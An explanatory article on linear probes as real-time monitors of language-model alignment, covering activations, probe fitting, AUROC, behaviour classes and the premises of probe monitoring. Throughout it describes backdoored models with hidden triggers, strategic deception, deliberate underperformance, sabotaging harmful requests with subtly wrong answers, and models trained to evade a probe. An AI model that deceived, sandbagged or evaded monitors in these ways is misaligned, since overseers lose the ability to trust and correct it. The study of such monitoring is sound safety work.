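# Linear probes as real-time monitors of a language model's alignment

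## Linear probes and the proposal to use them as monitors

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. Researchers first used probes to study what networks represent at different depths. AI developers and safety researchers have since adopted them to monitor language models as they run, flagging internal activity that resembles activity previously associated with bad behaviour. The most ambitious version monitors alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. A developer sorts the model's behaviour into classes such as helpful answers, evasive refusals and deceptive content, trains probes to recognise these classes, and runs the probes on every answer as the model produces it.

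### From text to activations

A language model's basic task is to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a transformer, the architecture behind most of these models, does this. The model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers), called an embedding, for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, 96 in OpenAI's GPT-3, each with two parts. An attention layer moves information from earlier tokens' vectors into the current token's vector, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's vector separately. After the last block, an "unembedding" step turns the current token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The system uses those scores to pick the next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

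Neither kind of layer replaces the vector it receives. Each one reads the vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. Elhage and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream, and at any depth it is simply a sum:

residual stream after layer k = embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer k

The residual stream has hundreds of entries per token in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. What a layer writes there remains unless a later layer cancels it.

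An activation is the vector of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. Most probes for language models use activations from the residual stream. A 500-token answer from a 60-layer model gives a probe's designer 30,000 of these to choose from, each thousands of numbers long.

A model's layers read from the residual stream by taking weighted sums of its entries (normalisation aside), so anything a weighted sum can extract is already in a form that later layers can use. The stream also has no preferred set of axes, because rotating it and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it in the same way would leave the model's output exactly the same. A single entry therefore need not mean anything on its own, and a probe has to use combinations of entries.

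### The probe

A linear probe multiplies each entry of an activation h by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For example, if an activation has only two entries, h = (2, 1), and the probe has w = (1.5, −1) and b = −1, the weighted sum is 1.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 2. Adding the constant gives 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73. A second activation, h = (1, 2), gives 1.5 − 2 − 1 = −1.5 and a score of about 0.18. The two points lie on opposite sides of the line where the sum is zero and the score is 0.5. With thousands of entries the line becomes a flat surface, but the score still depends only on which side of it an activation lies on and how far away. A score of 0.73 can mean a 73 per cent chance that the case is bad only if bad cases are as common in use as they were in the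 training data, and they are usually far rarer.

The method goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which attached a separate classifier to each layer of several image-recognition networks. The paper compares these probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine, because they learn their own weights but never influence the network they measure. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into categories, a probe on the raw image got the category wrong 99 per cent of the time. The error fell at almost every step through the network, to 31 per cent at the last block measured.

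A later layer cannot contain more information about the photograph than the earlier layers from which the network computed it. Alain and Bengio explain this result by saying that the information changes form, as the network gradually rearranges it until a weighted sum can separate the categories. A linear probe therefore measures how accessible a property is at a given layer. When the probe fails, the property may be absent or present in a form that no weighted sum can detect.

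### Finding the weights

Logistic regression is the standard way to find w and b. The developer collects activations from labelled cases, with 1 for the class of interest and 0 for everything else, and a fitting procedure looks for the weights with the lowest total loss. The loss is −log(score) for a positive case and −log(1 − score) for a negative one, so the score of 0.73 from the example gives a loss of 0.31 if the case was positive and 1.31 if it was not. The problem is convex, so the procedure cannot get stuck in a second-best solution. Since a probe can easily have more weights than there are labelled cases, practitioners usually add a penalty on large weights. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, treat logistic regression on the activations of one layer as the field's baseline method and apply it to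 a version of OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o.

The other common method needs no optimisation. It sets w to the average activation of the positive cases minus the average activation of the negative cases. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 2), then w = (2, −1), and b = −2.5 puts the boundary halfway between them. The activation (2, 1) now scores sigmoid(0.5), or about 0.62. This method has little room to overfit, so it suits small data sets, but it ignores how much the entries vary within each class. Logistic regression can learn to give less weight to an entry that differs between the classes on average but is noisy from case to case.

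*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows why a difference of means and a probe's weights should not be treated as the same thing, though people often call either one "the direction" for refusal or honesty. A difference of means is a displacement from one place in activation space to another, whereas probe weights are a rule for scoring a position. If the first entry of every activation is multiplied by ten, the displacement (2, −1) becomes (20, −1), but the probe weights (1.5, −1) must become (0.15, −1) to keep all the scores the same. So a vector that changes a model's behaviour when added to the activations is not necessarily a good detector, and a good detector does not necessarily change the model's behaviour when added.

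### Why a simple reader

A larger classifier, such as a small neural network, can draw curved boundaries and will often score a little higher than a linear one. Researchers who still choose a linear probe usually do so because a more powerful probe may learn the task itself and reveal little about the model. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure this problem. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. They then built a control task in which every word in the vocabulary got a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not encode these random labels, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's label.

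On the real task, the linear probe reached 97.2 per cent accuracy and an MLP with one hidden layer reached 97.3. On the random labels, the linear probe reached 71.2 per cent and the MLP 92.8. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between real and random accuracy the probe's selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the MLP. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), when selectivity is low, one cannot tell whether the probe has exploited spurious features. Linearity reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since the linear probe still memorised many of the random labels. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer to ten units also helped, raising its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task.

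Even for someone who only wants an alarm, it matters whether the skill lies in the model or in the classifier. A bigger classifier may catch more bad answers, but a probe for rare misconduct has few real examples to learn from, which is when memorising does most harm. In monitoring, there is also a risk that a strong classifier could use the plentiful information that activations carry about the words on the page to reconstruct the text and judge that. It would then be a text monitor, a system that judges only what the model receives and writes, and would have the same blind spots.

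A linear probe cannot detect some combinations of features, even when it can detect each feature separately. For example, a model might represent two features, each 0 or 1, where the bad cases are those in which exactly one of them is 1. A linear probe with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b would need w₁ + b and w₂ + b to be positive, and b and w₁ + w₂ + b to be negative. Adding the first pair makes w₁ + w₂ + 2b positive, and adding the second pair makes the same quantity negative, so no such weights exist. Lying could present this problem, because a lie is a mismatch between what a speaker believes and what the speaker asserts, and a model could represent both linearly without representing the mismatch.

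Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a principled basis for choosing which probes to try next. They prove that if two models give identical outputs through a linear final step, their last-layer activations differ (under mild conditions) only by an invertible linear map and a shift. If a family of probes does not depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, applying any such change to a probe in the family should give another probe in the family. Among families with a fixed number of free parameters that combine linearly, only polynomials up to a chosen degree meet this condition. Linear probes have degree one, while degree-two probes can also multiply weighted sums of activations together. On a task that required comparing information across tokens, degree-two probes raised AUROC, a measure of ranking explained below, by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points over linear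 probes in the Pythia family of open models.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Most work with probes relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that language models represent many meaningful properties as directions in activation space, so that simple linear operations can find them. Yao and colleagues argue that this is a family of claims that researchers often conflate. One is that moving from one concept to another always adds roughly the same vector, as it did for some word pairs in early language models. Another is that a weighted sum of the activation's values can recover the property. Other versions describe an activation as a sum of many feature directions, each with its own strength, or allow a single feature to occupy several dimensions.

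Some models represent the seven days of the week as a circle, which takes two dimensions, so no single direction captures it. A linear probe can still separate the weekend from the working week, because Saturday and Sunday are next to each other on the circle. But it could not separate Monday and Thursday from the other five days using only the circle, because they are not adjacent.

Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested steering vectors, which experimenters add to activations to push a model towards a concept. If such a vector encodes its concept, a sparse autoencoder (a tool that splits activations into many separate features) should find the matching feature in it. Across 950 concepts and four steering methods in Google's small model Gemma-2-2B-IT, the matching features were among the top twenty at most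 0.4 per cent of the time, which was no better than chance. This result counts against the idea that a vector must represent a concept if it steers the model towards it, or perhaps against using sparse autoencoders to test that idea. It is little evidence about whether a probe can read a property from activations. A monitor requires only that a weighted sum of activations recovers the property, though this must hold separately for each property it monitors.

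### How to measure a probe

A monitor turns a probe's scores into decisions by flagging every case that scores above a threshold the developer sets. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Suppose three bad cases score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor flags two of the bad cases and one of the harmless ones, so its recall is 2/3 and its false positive rate is 1/3.

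| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.50 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.35 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.25 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

No threshold classifies every case correctly, because one harmless case (0.6) outscores one bad case (0.4). AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the probe ranks cases without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random bad case scores above a random harmless one. The probe ranks eight of the nine pairs of bad and harmless cases correctly, so its AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is also the area under the curve of recall plotted against the false positive rate as the threshold changes.

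A monitor can have a high AUROC and still be useless. Suppose 5 per cent of harmless cases score above every bad case, and the rest score below. The AUROC is 0.95, but any threshold low enough to catch even one bad case also flags at least 5 per cent of harmless cases, which would swamp a service with millions of users with false alarms. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, faced this problem at Anthropic when they built probes to catch requests for help with biological weapons. They instead measured the area under the curve on a logarithmic scale, over false positive rates from 0.1 to 10 per cent, because performance in that range determines whether a classifier is fit for production.

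### The proposal and its seven premises

The case for monitoring activations starts from the fact that different internal processes can produce the same text. For example, one model may decline a question because it lacks the answer, while another declines in the same words to hide the answer. A monitor that reads only the text cannot distinguish the two, but their activations could differ because activations depend on the model's weights as well as the text.

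In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, to reason in internal vectors instead of written steps, and designed it so that its reasoning could change while its answers stayed mostly the same. One trigger in the prompt switched the model to the kind of reasoning it had learned from immoral examples, and a second trigger let that reasoning affect the answer. The model gave moral answers 94.2 per cent of the time with neither trigger and 91.7 per cent with the first alone, so someone who read only the answers would hardly notice the first trigger. With both triggers, the rate fell to 12.4 per cent.

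Ramjee then trained logistic regression probes to distinguish runs with both triggers from runs with only the second, and tested them on runs with the first trigger against runs with none. AUROC was 0.951 at the first internal reasoning step and fell to 0.651 by the sixth. The result shows that activations can separate cases whose outputs look nearly alike, but it is weaker evidence that the probe found misaligned reasoning. The training pair and the test pair both differ in whether the first trigger is present, so a probe that had only learned to detect traces of that trigger could produce the same figures.

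Monitoring has many advocates. Shallow Review's *Monitoring concepts*, an entry in a catalogue of AI safety research, describes the aim as cheap monitors that flag hidden misalignment in deployed systems even when overt behaviour is safe. Anthropic advanced the idea with probes for "sleeper agents", models that misbehave only when a trigger appears. It trained those probes on yes/no answers to simple questions, with no examples of the trigger or the misbehaviour.

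The version with behaviour classes is in circulation but has no recognised author. The closest published work is *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models*, which divides misaligned conduct into 18 indicators and trains linear probes to detect them. Across five kinds of misbehaviour, on test conversations unlike the training data, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.935, matching a strong language model acting as judge. This is impressive for such small classifiers, but it supports using them only as a cheaper substitute for a judge. It doesn't show that they would catch what a judge would miss, which is also part of the proposal.

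Set out as an argument, the proposal has seven premises.

1. The behaviour classes are well defined. A stated test puts every case into one class and only one. Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, show one way to build such classes, for a study of learning: two inputs belong together when the model's relevant behaviour on them agrees in every context under consideration.
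2. Each class corresponds to an internal state worth watching. Similar answers might come from quite different states, as with the two polite refusals, and one state might produce answers in several classes.
3. That state is linearly readable. Some weighted sum of the entries of an activation separates it from the others.
4. It is readable in time, before the harmful words reach a user or the model carries out a harmful action. A signal can also fade, as it did over Ramjee's six steps, so a late reading may be a poor one.
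5. The reading carries over to new cases. Users bring topics, languages and tricks that the training data did not contain, and the worst misconduct may be of a kind for which nobody had an example.
6. The score tracks the state and not something that accompanies it, such as a trigger, a topic or a tone of voice.
7. All this survives further training. Developers keep updating their models, and an update can move or reshape the activations while the probe's weights stay where they were.

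A high probe score is good reason to stop or review an answer only if the score arrives in time, the probe still works after the model is updated, and the score tracks the bad state it is meant to detect. If the score arrives too late, probes can still be used to search stored conversations for misconduct. If an update breaks a probe, the developer can fit another, provided somebody notices. A score that tracks the wrong thing is harder to recover from, because the probe will perform very well on any test set in which the wrong thing and the bad state occur together.

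## Sorting a model's behaviour into equivalence classes

Before anyone can train the proposed probe, people or other models must label thousands of answers as helpful, evasive or deceptive. The probe will learn whatever rule those labels follow. Premise 1 is that this rule is a stated test that puts every case into exactly one class.

Mathematicians call a rule of this kind an equivalence relation. Every case must be equivalent to itself. If x is equivalent to y, then y must be equivalent to x, and if y is also equivalent to z, then x must be equivalent to z. Such a rule puts each case in exactly one group. The groups are called equivalence classes, and together they form a partition of the cases.

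"Born in the same calendar year" meets all the conditions, but "born within a year of each other" does not, because Ann can be ten months older than Bob and Bob ten months older than Carol, which makes Ann twenty months older than Carol. "About equally evasive" also fails, since a series of answers, each barely more evasive than the last, can run from a direct answer to a completely evasive one. The safe way to get an equivalence relation is to choose a function and treat two cases as equivalent when it returns the same value for both.

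### Park and Choi's definition

Park and Choi do this for language models. They start from a computation f that an analyst wants to study, such as deciding whether to give users what they ask for. A model with parameters θ (its weights) receives an input x in a context c and produces a result, f_θ(x; c). An observation map ρ keeps only the part of the result that matters, here "gave it" or "did not give it". Two inputs are then equivalent when the observed results agree throughout a stated range of contexts, Γ:

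x ≡ x′ if and only if ρ(f_θ(x; c)) = ρ(f_θ(x′; c)) for every c in Γ

Suppose one input asks how to pick a lock, another asks how to sharpen a kitchen knife, and a model answers both. If Γ contains only the bare question, the two inputs belong to the same class. Suppose Γ also contains a context in which the user has just complained that an ex-partner changed the locks. If the model then explains how to sharpen the knife but not how to pick the lock, the inputs belong to different classes.

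The classes depend just as much on ρ and θ. A map that also records the reason for declining will split a class that a coarser map leaves whole, and further training can change the partition by changing the weights. Park and Choi add that two inputs with the same output label do not belong in the same class if the model's behaviour on them differs in other ways relevant to f. So a partition is defined only for a particular choice of model, contexts and test, and a developer cannot discover a ready-made list of behaviour classes inside the model.

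Park and Choi's paper is about learning and revision, not monitoring. They taught models to label multiples of 2 as positive, leaving out multiples of 4, and then taught them that multiples of 4 are negative. Most models learned the exception, but their accuracy fell further on the remaining multiples of 2 than on multiples of 5, which were also labelled positive. This fits the idea that the models had been treating all multiples of 2 as the same case. But Park and Choi tested only the models' behaviour and did not look for corresponding states in the activations. The proposal can use their definition, but their results don't show that a probe would find the classes.

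The definition also needs adapting, because it sorts inputs, while a monitor has to judge a conversation in progress. One could let x be the conversation up to some token and let Γ contain the ways it might continue. That is close to the definition's origin in automata theory, where two strings are equivalent if a machine accepts both or rejects both whenever the same continuation is added to each. For example, if a machine accepts strings of digits that contain an even number of 1s, then 10110 and 1 are equivalent, because both contain an odd number and adding the same digits to each changes both counts equally. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, when there are finitely many such classes, they correspond exactly to the states of the smallest machine that accepts the same strings. A similar match between behaviour classes and internal states in language models would be very useful for monitoring,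 but Park and Choi offer the theorem only as a precedent.

Testing models in a narrow range of contexts can hide large differences between them. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, so a move is legal whenever its column has room. It shows two boards with the same legal next moves. The shortest sequence that is legal on one board but not the other has four moves, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves fail to distinguish them. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states. A test that checks one move at a time would score it almost as highly as a program that tracks the board perfectly. Similarly, a developer who tests a language model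 on a few hundred ordinary prompts could miss misbehaviour that appears only after a rare trigger.

### Where researchers draw the lines

The boundary between helping and refusing is fairly clear. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and sorted the responses by what they provided rather than what they announced, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then comply, or the reverse. The models complied fully in 17 per cent of cases, complied partly in 4 per cent, and returned a message that did not comply in 77 per cent. Two people who independently coded 100 responses agreed on every one, though only after three rounds of pilot coding and revision.

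Finer distinctions are harder for the language models that usually do the labelling at scale. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 applied the same codebook, they agreed well on whether a response complied. They agreed less on whether a refusal recommended a morally better alternative, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues say that some labels are inherently ambiguous, because a response can mix ethical language, talk of policy and a safer suggestion.

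Papers disagree more seriously about how to classify evasive answers. Suppose someone asks for help with a crime and the model replies with confident instructions that do not work. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) calls this pseudo-compliance and separates it from soft refusal, in which the model steers the user towards something harmless without saying no. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) labels an answer as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core information. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports that some models answer malicious requests with text that sounds harmful but is subtly wrong, and treats this as dishonesty.

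When a model quietly sabotages a criminal's request by giving useless instructions, the observation map determines whether that behaviour counts as a refusal, a deception or a category of its own. Each choice makes sense for its purpose, but a developer building a monitor has to pick one, because the choice determines whether the monitor should raise an alarm.

Lee and Kondor had to make such choices when they used a language model to label thousands of responses as "comply", "refuse" or "ambiguous". They wrote six rulings for edge cases. For example, a disclaimer followed by the harmful content counts as compliance, and so does a story that contains the harmful specifics. An answer that stays on the topic but leaves out the usable details counts as a refusal. If a prompt is harmless but incomplete, a response that asks for the missing information counts as ambiguous. The rulings are sensible,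 but someone else could reasonably have decided some of them differently, and a probe trained on the resulting labels would have learned a different boundary.

### Hard cases

Deception is harder to label than refusal because the text alone often doesn't show whether a model is being deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Their example of a doubtful case is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then goes out to play. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, habit becomes the more likely explanation.

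Smith and colleagues recommend testing language models in a similar way, by changing the prompt to alter what the model believes and observing how its actions change. In Park and Choi's terms, the label depends on behaviour across Γ, and a single transcript shows only one context. This makes the three labels hard to apply to several kinds of answer.

A model might write an accurate guide to a medicine but knowingly give one wrong dose. Most of the guide is then helpful, and one sentence is deceptive. A developer could label each sentence separately, but if the model believed the dose was right, the identical sentence would be an honest mistake, which none of the three labels covers.

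A model that says it can't open an attachment when it knows it can is both refusing and lying. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) has a category for refusals that cite the model's nature or inability, but the category doesn't record whether the claim is true, and the same denial can be true for one model and a lie for another. Only 1 per cent of the refusals that Li and colleagues collected cited inability, so the problem may be rare for plainly harmful requests.

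An **open refusal**, such as "I won't help with that, because someone could get hurt", is neither helpful in the intended sense, nor evasive, nor deceptive. In the study by Li and colleagues, 90 per cent of the refusals were explicit. If a scheme's only class for refusals is "evasive", most of these refusals don't fit it, and a developer who labelled them that way would train the probe to classify openness about refusing as evasion.

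**Deliberate underperformance** in a test of dangerous abilities produces what look like ordinary errors. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* includes it among its examples of deception. Checking for statements the model knows are false would catch a deliberately wrong answer to a factual question, but it could miss a deliberately broken program, which may contain no statements.

**A lie told in role-play.** A user asks for a swindler's sales pitch, and the model writes one with claims that it has reason to think are false and that the user knows are false. Smith and colleagues consider it unclear whether lies in role-play count as strategic deception. Researchers often use them anyway, because it has been hard to get the usual assistant persona to deceive anyone. Smith and colleagues also found that a prompt sometimes appears to change what the model believes, in which case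 a statement that contradicts its usual answer may be sincere.

Many of these problems go away if the developer asks three yes-or-no questions about each response instead of choosing one of three labels.

| Response | Delivers what the user asked for? | Openly declines? | Knowingly misleads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Yes | No | No |
| Fluent answer with a planted falsehood | Yes, mostly | No | Yes |
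| Instructions the model knows will not work | No | No | Yes |
| Open refusal with a true reason | No | Yes | No |
| Refusal with a false reason | No | Yes | Yes |
| Announced refusal, then the full content | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deliberately poor work | No | No | Yes |
| Change of subject, honest mistake or garbled text | No | No | No |

The three questions partition responses by their eight possible combinations of answers, provided a rule turns "mostly" into yes or no. Some very different responses still fall into the same class, as the last row shows. Such responses occur in practice. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, some models trained to avoid a harmfulness probe produced garbled text in a large share of their responses and refused explicitly in at most 1 per cent. A developer who cares about the difference needs a fourth question. The last column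 also depends on what the model believes and what it would do in other contexts.

### One classifier or three probes

A developer can build the choice between exclusive and overlapping classes into the classifier itself. A three-way linear classifier has one set of weights for each class. It computes a weighted sum for each and passes the three sums through a function called softmax, which turns them into shares that add up to 1:

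share of class k = e^(score of k) / (sum of e^(score) over all three classes)

Suppose activations have two entries and the weights are (1, 0) for helpful, (−1, 1) for refusal and (−1, −1) for deceptive, with no added constants. The activation (−0.5, −2) gives these scores:

- helpful: 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × (−2) = −0.5
- refusal: −1 × (−0.5) + 1 × (−2) = −1.5
- deceptive: −1 × (−0.5) − 1 × (−2) = 2.5

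The exponentials are about 0.61, 0.22 and 12.18, which add up to 13.01. The deceptive class's share is 12.18 / 13.01, or about 94 per cent.

Three separate probes would put each score through its own sigmoid. With the same weights they give 0.38 for helpful, 0.18 for refusal and 0.92 for deceptive, so the two methods agree here. They differ on the activation (−3, 0), where refusal and deceptive both score 3. The three-way classifier gives each about 50 per cent, which looks like uncertainty between them. The separate probes give each 0.95, which is correct for a refusal that gives a false reason.

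Cases that fit no class cause the opposite problem. If we subtract 2 from every score, the activation (1, 0) has scores of −1, −3 and −3. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so it still gives the helpful class a probability of 79 per cent. The separate probes give 0.27, 0.05 and 0.05, so at a threshold of 0.5 the case would be assigned to no class.

Separate probes therefore suit overlapping labels better. *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) used one probe for refusal and another for harmfulness to study a model working as a research agent. Its harmfulness data labelled refused harmful requests as harmless, so a response could count as both a refusal and harmless. However, three probes can return eight different combinations of labels, and someone has to decide how the monitor should respond to each.

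### The classes a probe makes

A probe also creates its own equivalence classes, whatever labels it learns from. Suppose the activations in the example had a third entry, with a weight of zero in all three classes. The activations (−0.5, −2, 7) and (−0.5, −2, −7) would then get identical scores, although they may be far apart and may lead the model to do quite different things. In general, adding a vector v to an activation leaves a probe's score unchanged whenever w·v = 0. For a single probe on activations with 4,000 entries, the vectors that meet this condition form a space of 3,999 dimensions.

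Lee and Kondor make this precise for a whole bank of probes. The probe-invisible subspace K consists of every vector that can be added to an activation without changing any of the scores. If H is the full space of activations, then in the "probe-visible quotient" H/K, two activations count as the same point if they differ by a vector in K, so each point is an equivalence class of activations. In the example, K is the third axis and the quotient is the plane of the first two entries.

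Adding probes doesn't always make more of the activation visible. In the example, the helpful score is always minus half the sum of the refusal and deception scores (−½ × (−1.5 + 2.5) = −0.5), so a developer with those two probes would learn nothing more about the activation from the helpful probe. Lee and Kondor also warn about near-duplicate probes, which barely enlarge the visible space and make calculations with it less stable. They use the quotient to transfer probes from one model to another, which raises separate questions about generalisation.

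### What identical outputs imply

Their theorem about models with identical outputs concerns the last activation before a model scores the possible next tokens. Call this activation h_A in model A and h_B in model B. The theorem has four conditions:

- h_A and h_B have the same number of entries, d.
- The two models give every token the same score on every input in the comparison.
- Model A's activations on those inputs span all d dimensions, so no direction goes unused.
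- Both matrices of output weights have rank d, so no change in an activation leaves every token's score the same.

Then exactly one invertible matrix G satisfies h_B = G h_A for every input. Let L be a square matrix whose rows are the output weights of d tokens, chosen so that their weights in model A are linearly independent. Let V be the matching matrix for model B, which is also invertible. Because the scores are equal, V h_B = L h_A, so h_B = V⁻¹L h_A.

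If the final step also adds a constant to each token's score, the activations can also differ by a fixed shift, which makes the relation affine. Lee and Kondor prove a version for models that match only in their output probabilities, with a slightly stronger condition on the output weights. In another version, if the models' scores nearly match, their activations must nearly match after a linear map, unless the output weights almost cancel some direction.

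It follows that every linear probe on model A's final layer has a counterpart on model B's that gives the same score on every input. The case for monitoring relies on different internal processes producing the same text. This can still happen, because the theorem requires the models to give equal scores to every token across a wide set of inputs. Two models can write the same reply in one conversation while giving different scores to the tokens they did not choose, and they can diverge completely in the next conversation. Even when the theorem applies, the models' earlier layers can differ, and probes can read those too.

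### When the two sets of classes coincide

A probe's verdicts match the behaviour classes if two cases get the same verdict exactly when the stated test puts them in the same class. The verdicts won't match if the classes differ only in the probe's invisible subspace. If (−0.5, −2, 7) came from an honest answer and (−0.5, −2, −7) from a lie, no threshold on the existing scores could separate them. Another probe that gave weight to the third entry could separate them, if the developer had examples to train it on.

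The shape of a class can also prevent a linear probe from matching it. A three-way linear classifier assigns each class a convex region, so any activation on the straight line between two that it labels "deceptive" is also labelled "deceptive". If planted falsehoods and deliberate underperformance lie on opposite sides of a group of honest answers, no choice of weights can put both in the deceptive class and leave the honest answers out.

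Lee and Kondor had a similar difficulty with a class they call policy error, which covers complying with a harmful request and refusing a harmless one. They trained one probe to recognise risky prompts and another to recognise refusals, and both were nearly perfect, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.992. A linear combination of the two scores detected policy errors with an AUROC of 0.906. Allowing the combination to multiply the scores as well raised the AUROC to 0.976.

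Γ creates a deeper problem, because an activation comes from one run in one context, while the behaviour class may depend on what the model would do in many others. The classes coincide only if the activation during a lie already differs depending on whether the model would adapt its story for a sceptical listener or repeat it out of habit. The states of a minimal automaton carry such information about the future by construction, but it is an empirical question whether one layer's activation in a language model carries it in a form that a weighted sum can use.

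A developer can check whether the probe's classes match those of the stated test only on the cases in the test set. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI models, found that its deception probes sometimes fired when a model honestly confessed to an earlier deception. The stated test puts a confession and a lie in different classes, but the probes sometimes put them in the same one. A developer whose test set contained only lies and ordinary answers would have missed this mismatch.

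## What an internal alignment state could be

Premise 2 is that each behaviour class corresponds to an internal state worth watching. That alignment state would be whatever inside the model makes its present conduct aligned or misaligned, and at least five different things fit the description:

- Situation: what the model takes its circumstances to be, such as a test, a game or real work for a customer.
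- Belief: what it takes to be true about the matter at hand.
- Next action: what it is about to write or do.
- Intention: the result it is trying to bring about in this conversation.
- Values: what it favours in general, across situations.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) explains why it matters whether a probe detects belief, desire or intention. These attitudes can all have the same content. A system that represents a war might believe that one has broken out, or it might have one as its goal. A probe that had only learned to detect the topic would fire in both cases. Chalmers allows a broad sense in which even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal, so a model does not need a mind for these distinctions to apply.

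Suppose a company uses AI agents to pay its invoices. Any two of the five can come apart:

| Same | Different | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Belief | Two agents know they are handling a real invoice. One thinks it is genuine and the other thinks it is forged. |
| Situation | Next action | Two agents recognise a phishing email. One reports it and the other pays. |
| Situation | Intention | Two agents know they are in a test. One tries to do the work, and the other tries to look harmless until its release. |
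| Values | Situation | Two equally honest agents get the same invoice. One takes it for a test and the other takes it for real. |
| Next action | Belief | Two agents pay the same forged invoice, but only one knows that it is forged. |
| Belief | Intention | Two agents believe a thief has the password. One tries to lock the account and the other tries to help the thief. |
| Values | Belief | Two agents care equally about the company's money. A forged letter fools one of them. |
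| Next action | Intention | Two agents are about to email the finance director. One wants to warn her and the other wants to distract her. |
| Next action | Values | An honest agent and a crooked one both pay a genuine bill, the crooked one because an auditor is watching. |
| Values | Intention | Two agents are equally honest, but the company has asked one to send staff fake phishing emails as a drill, so it intends to mislead them. |

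A model's view of its situation is technically also a belief, but it needs separate treatment because a probe can often detect it from the prompt alone and then be mistaken for a predictor of harmful actions. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi) investigates this confusion.

### What can change while the model answers

Chalmers distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from dispositional ones, which are usually inactive, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, roughly speaking, activations encode the occurrent attitudes and weights encode the dispositional ones.

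The first four items on the list can change from one token to the next. An agent may revise its view of the situation when an email mentions a drill, or its belief about an invoice when the bank returns a warning. Its next action changes constantly. An intention usually lasts longer, but it can appear or disappear partway through an answer. Values in the general sense can't change this way, because the weights stay fixed while the model answers. A probe that read them directly would give the same score on every token of every conversation. A developer could use it to compare two versions of a model, but not to warn about a particular answer. Different contexts do bring out different dispositions in a model, and a real-time monitor could at best detect which ones the current context brings out.

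Probes also suit some attitudes better than others. Chalmers gives the example of a network trained on the board game Othello, where researchers could train a probe to read whether a square held a black tile because they knew the true state of the board. When they altered the activation to indicate a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile, which is good evidence that it was using the information. Researchers usually can't check a probe for goals against a known answer in this way, so Chalmers thinks that probing works for belief-like attitudes but doesn't obviously extend to goals.

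Researchers sometimes measure a model's beliefs and call the result alignment. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) took pairs of statements such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". They added "Yes" or "No" to each statement and trained a probe, without labels, to give the two versions complementary scores. They then checked whether 16 models' activations separated the harmful statements from the safe ones. This is a reasonable test of what a model takes to be true, but a model could pass it and still treat women unfairly when it sorts job applications.

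### Why belief is hard to establish

Smith and colleagues think a working deception detector would be valuable, but argue that nobody can yet show that one works. A convincing test needs both clearly deceptive and clearly honest cases, and whether a case is deceptive or honest depends on the model's beliefs and goals.

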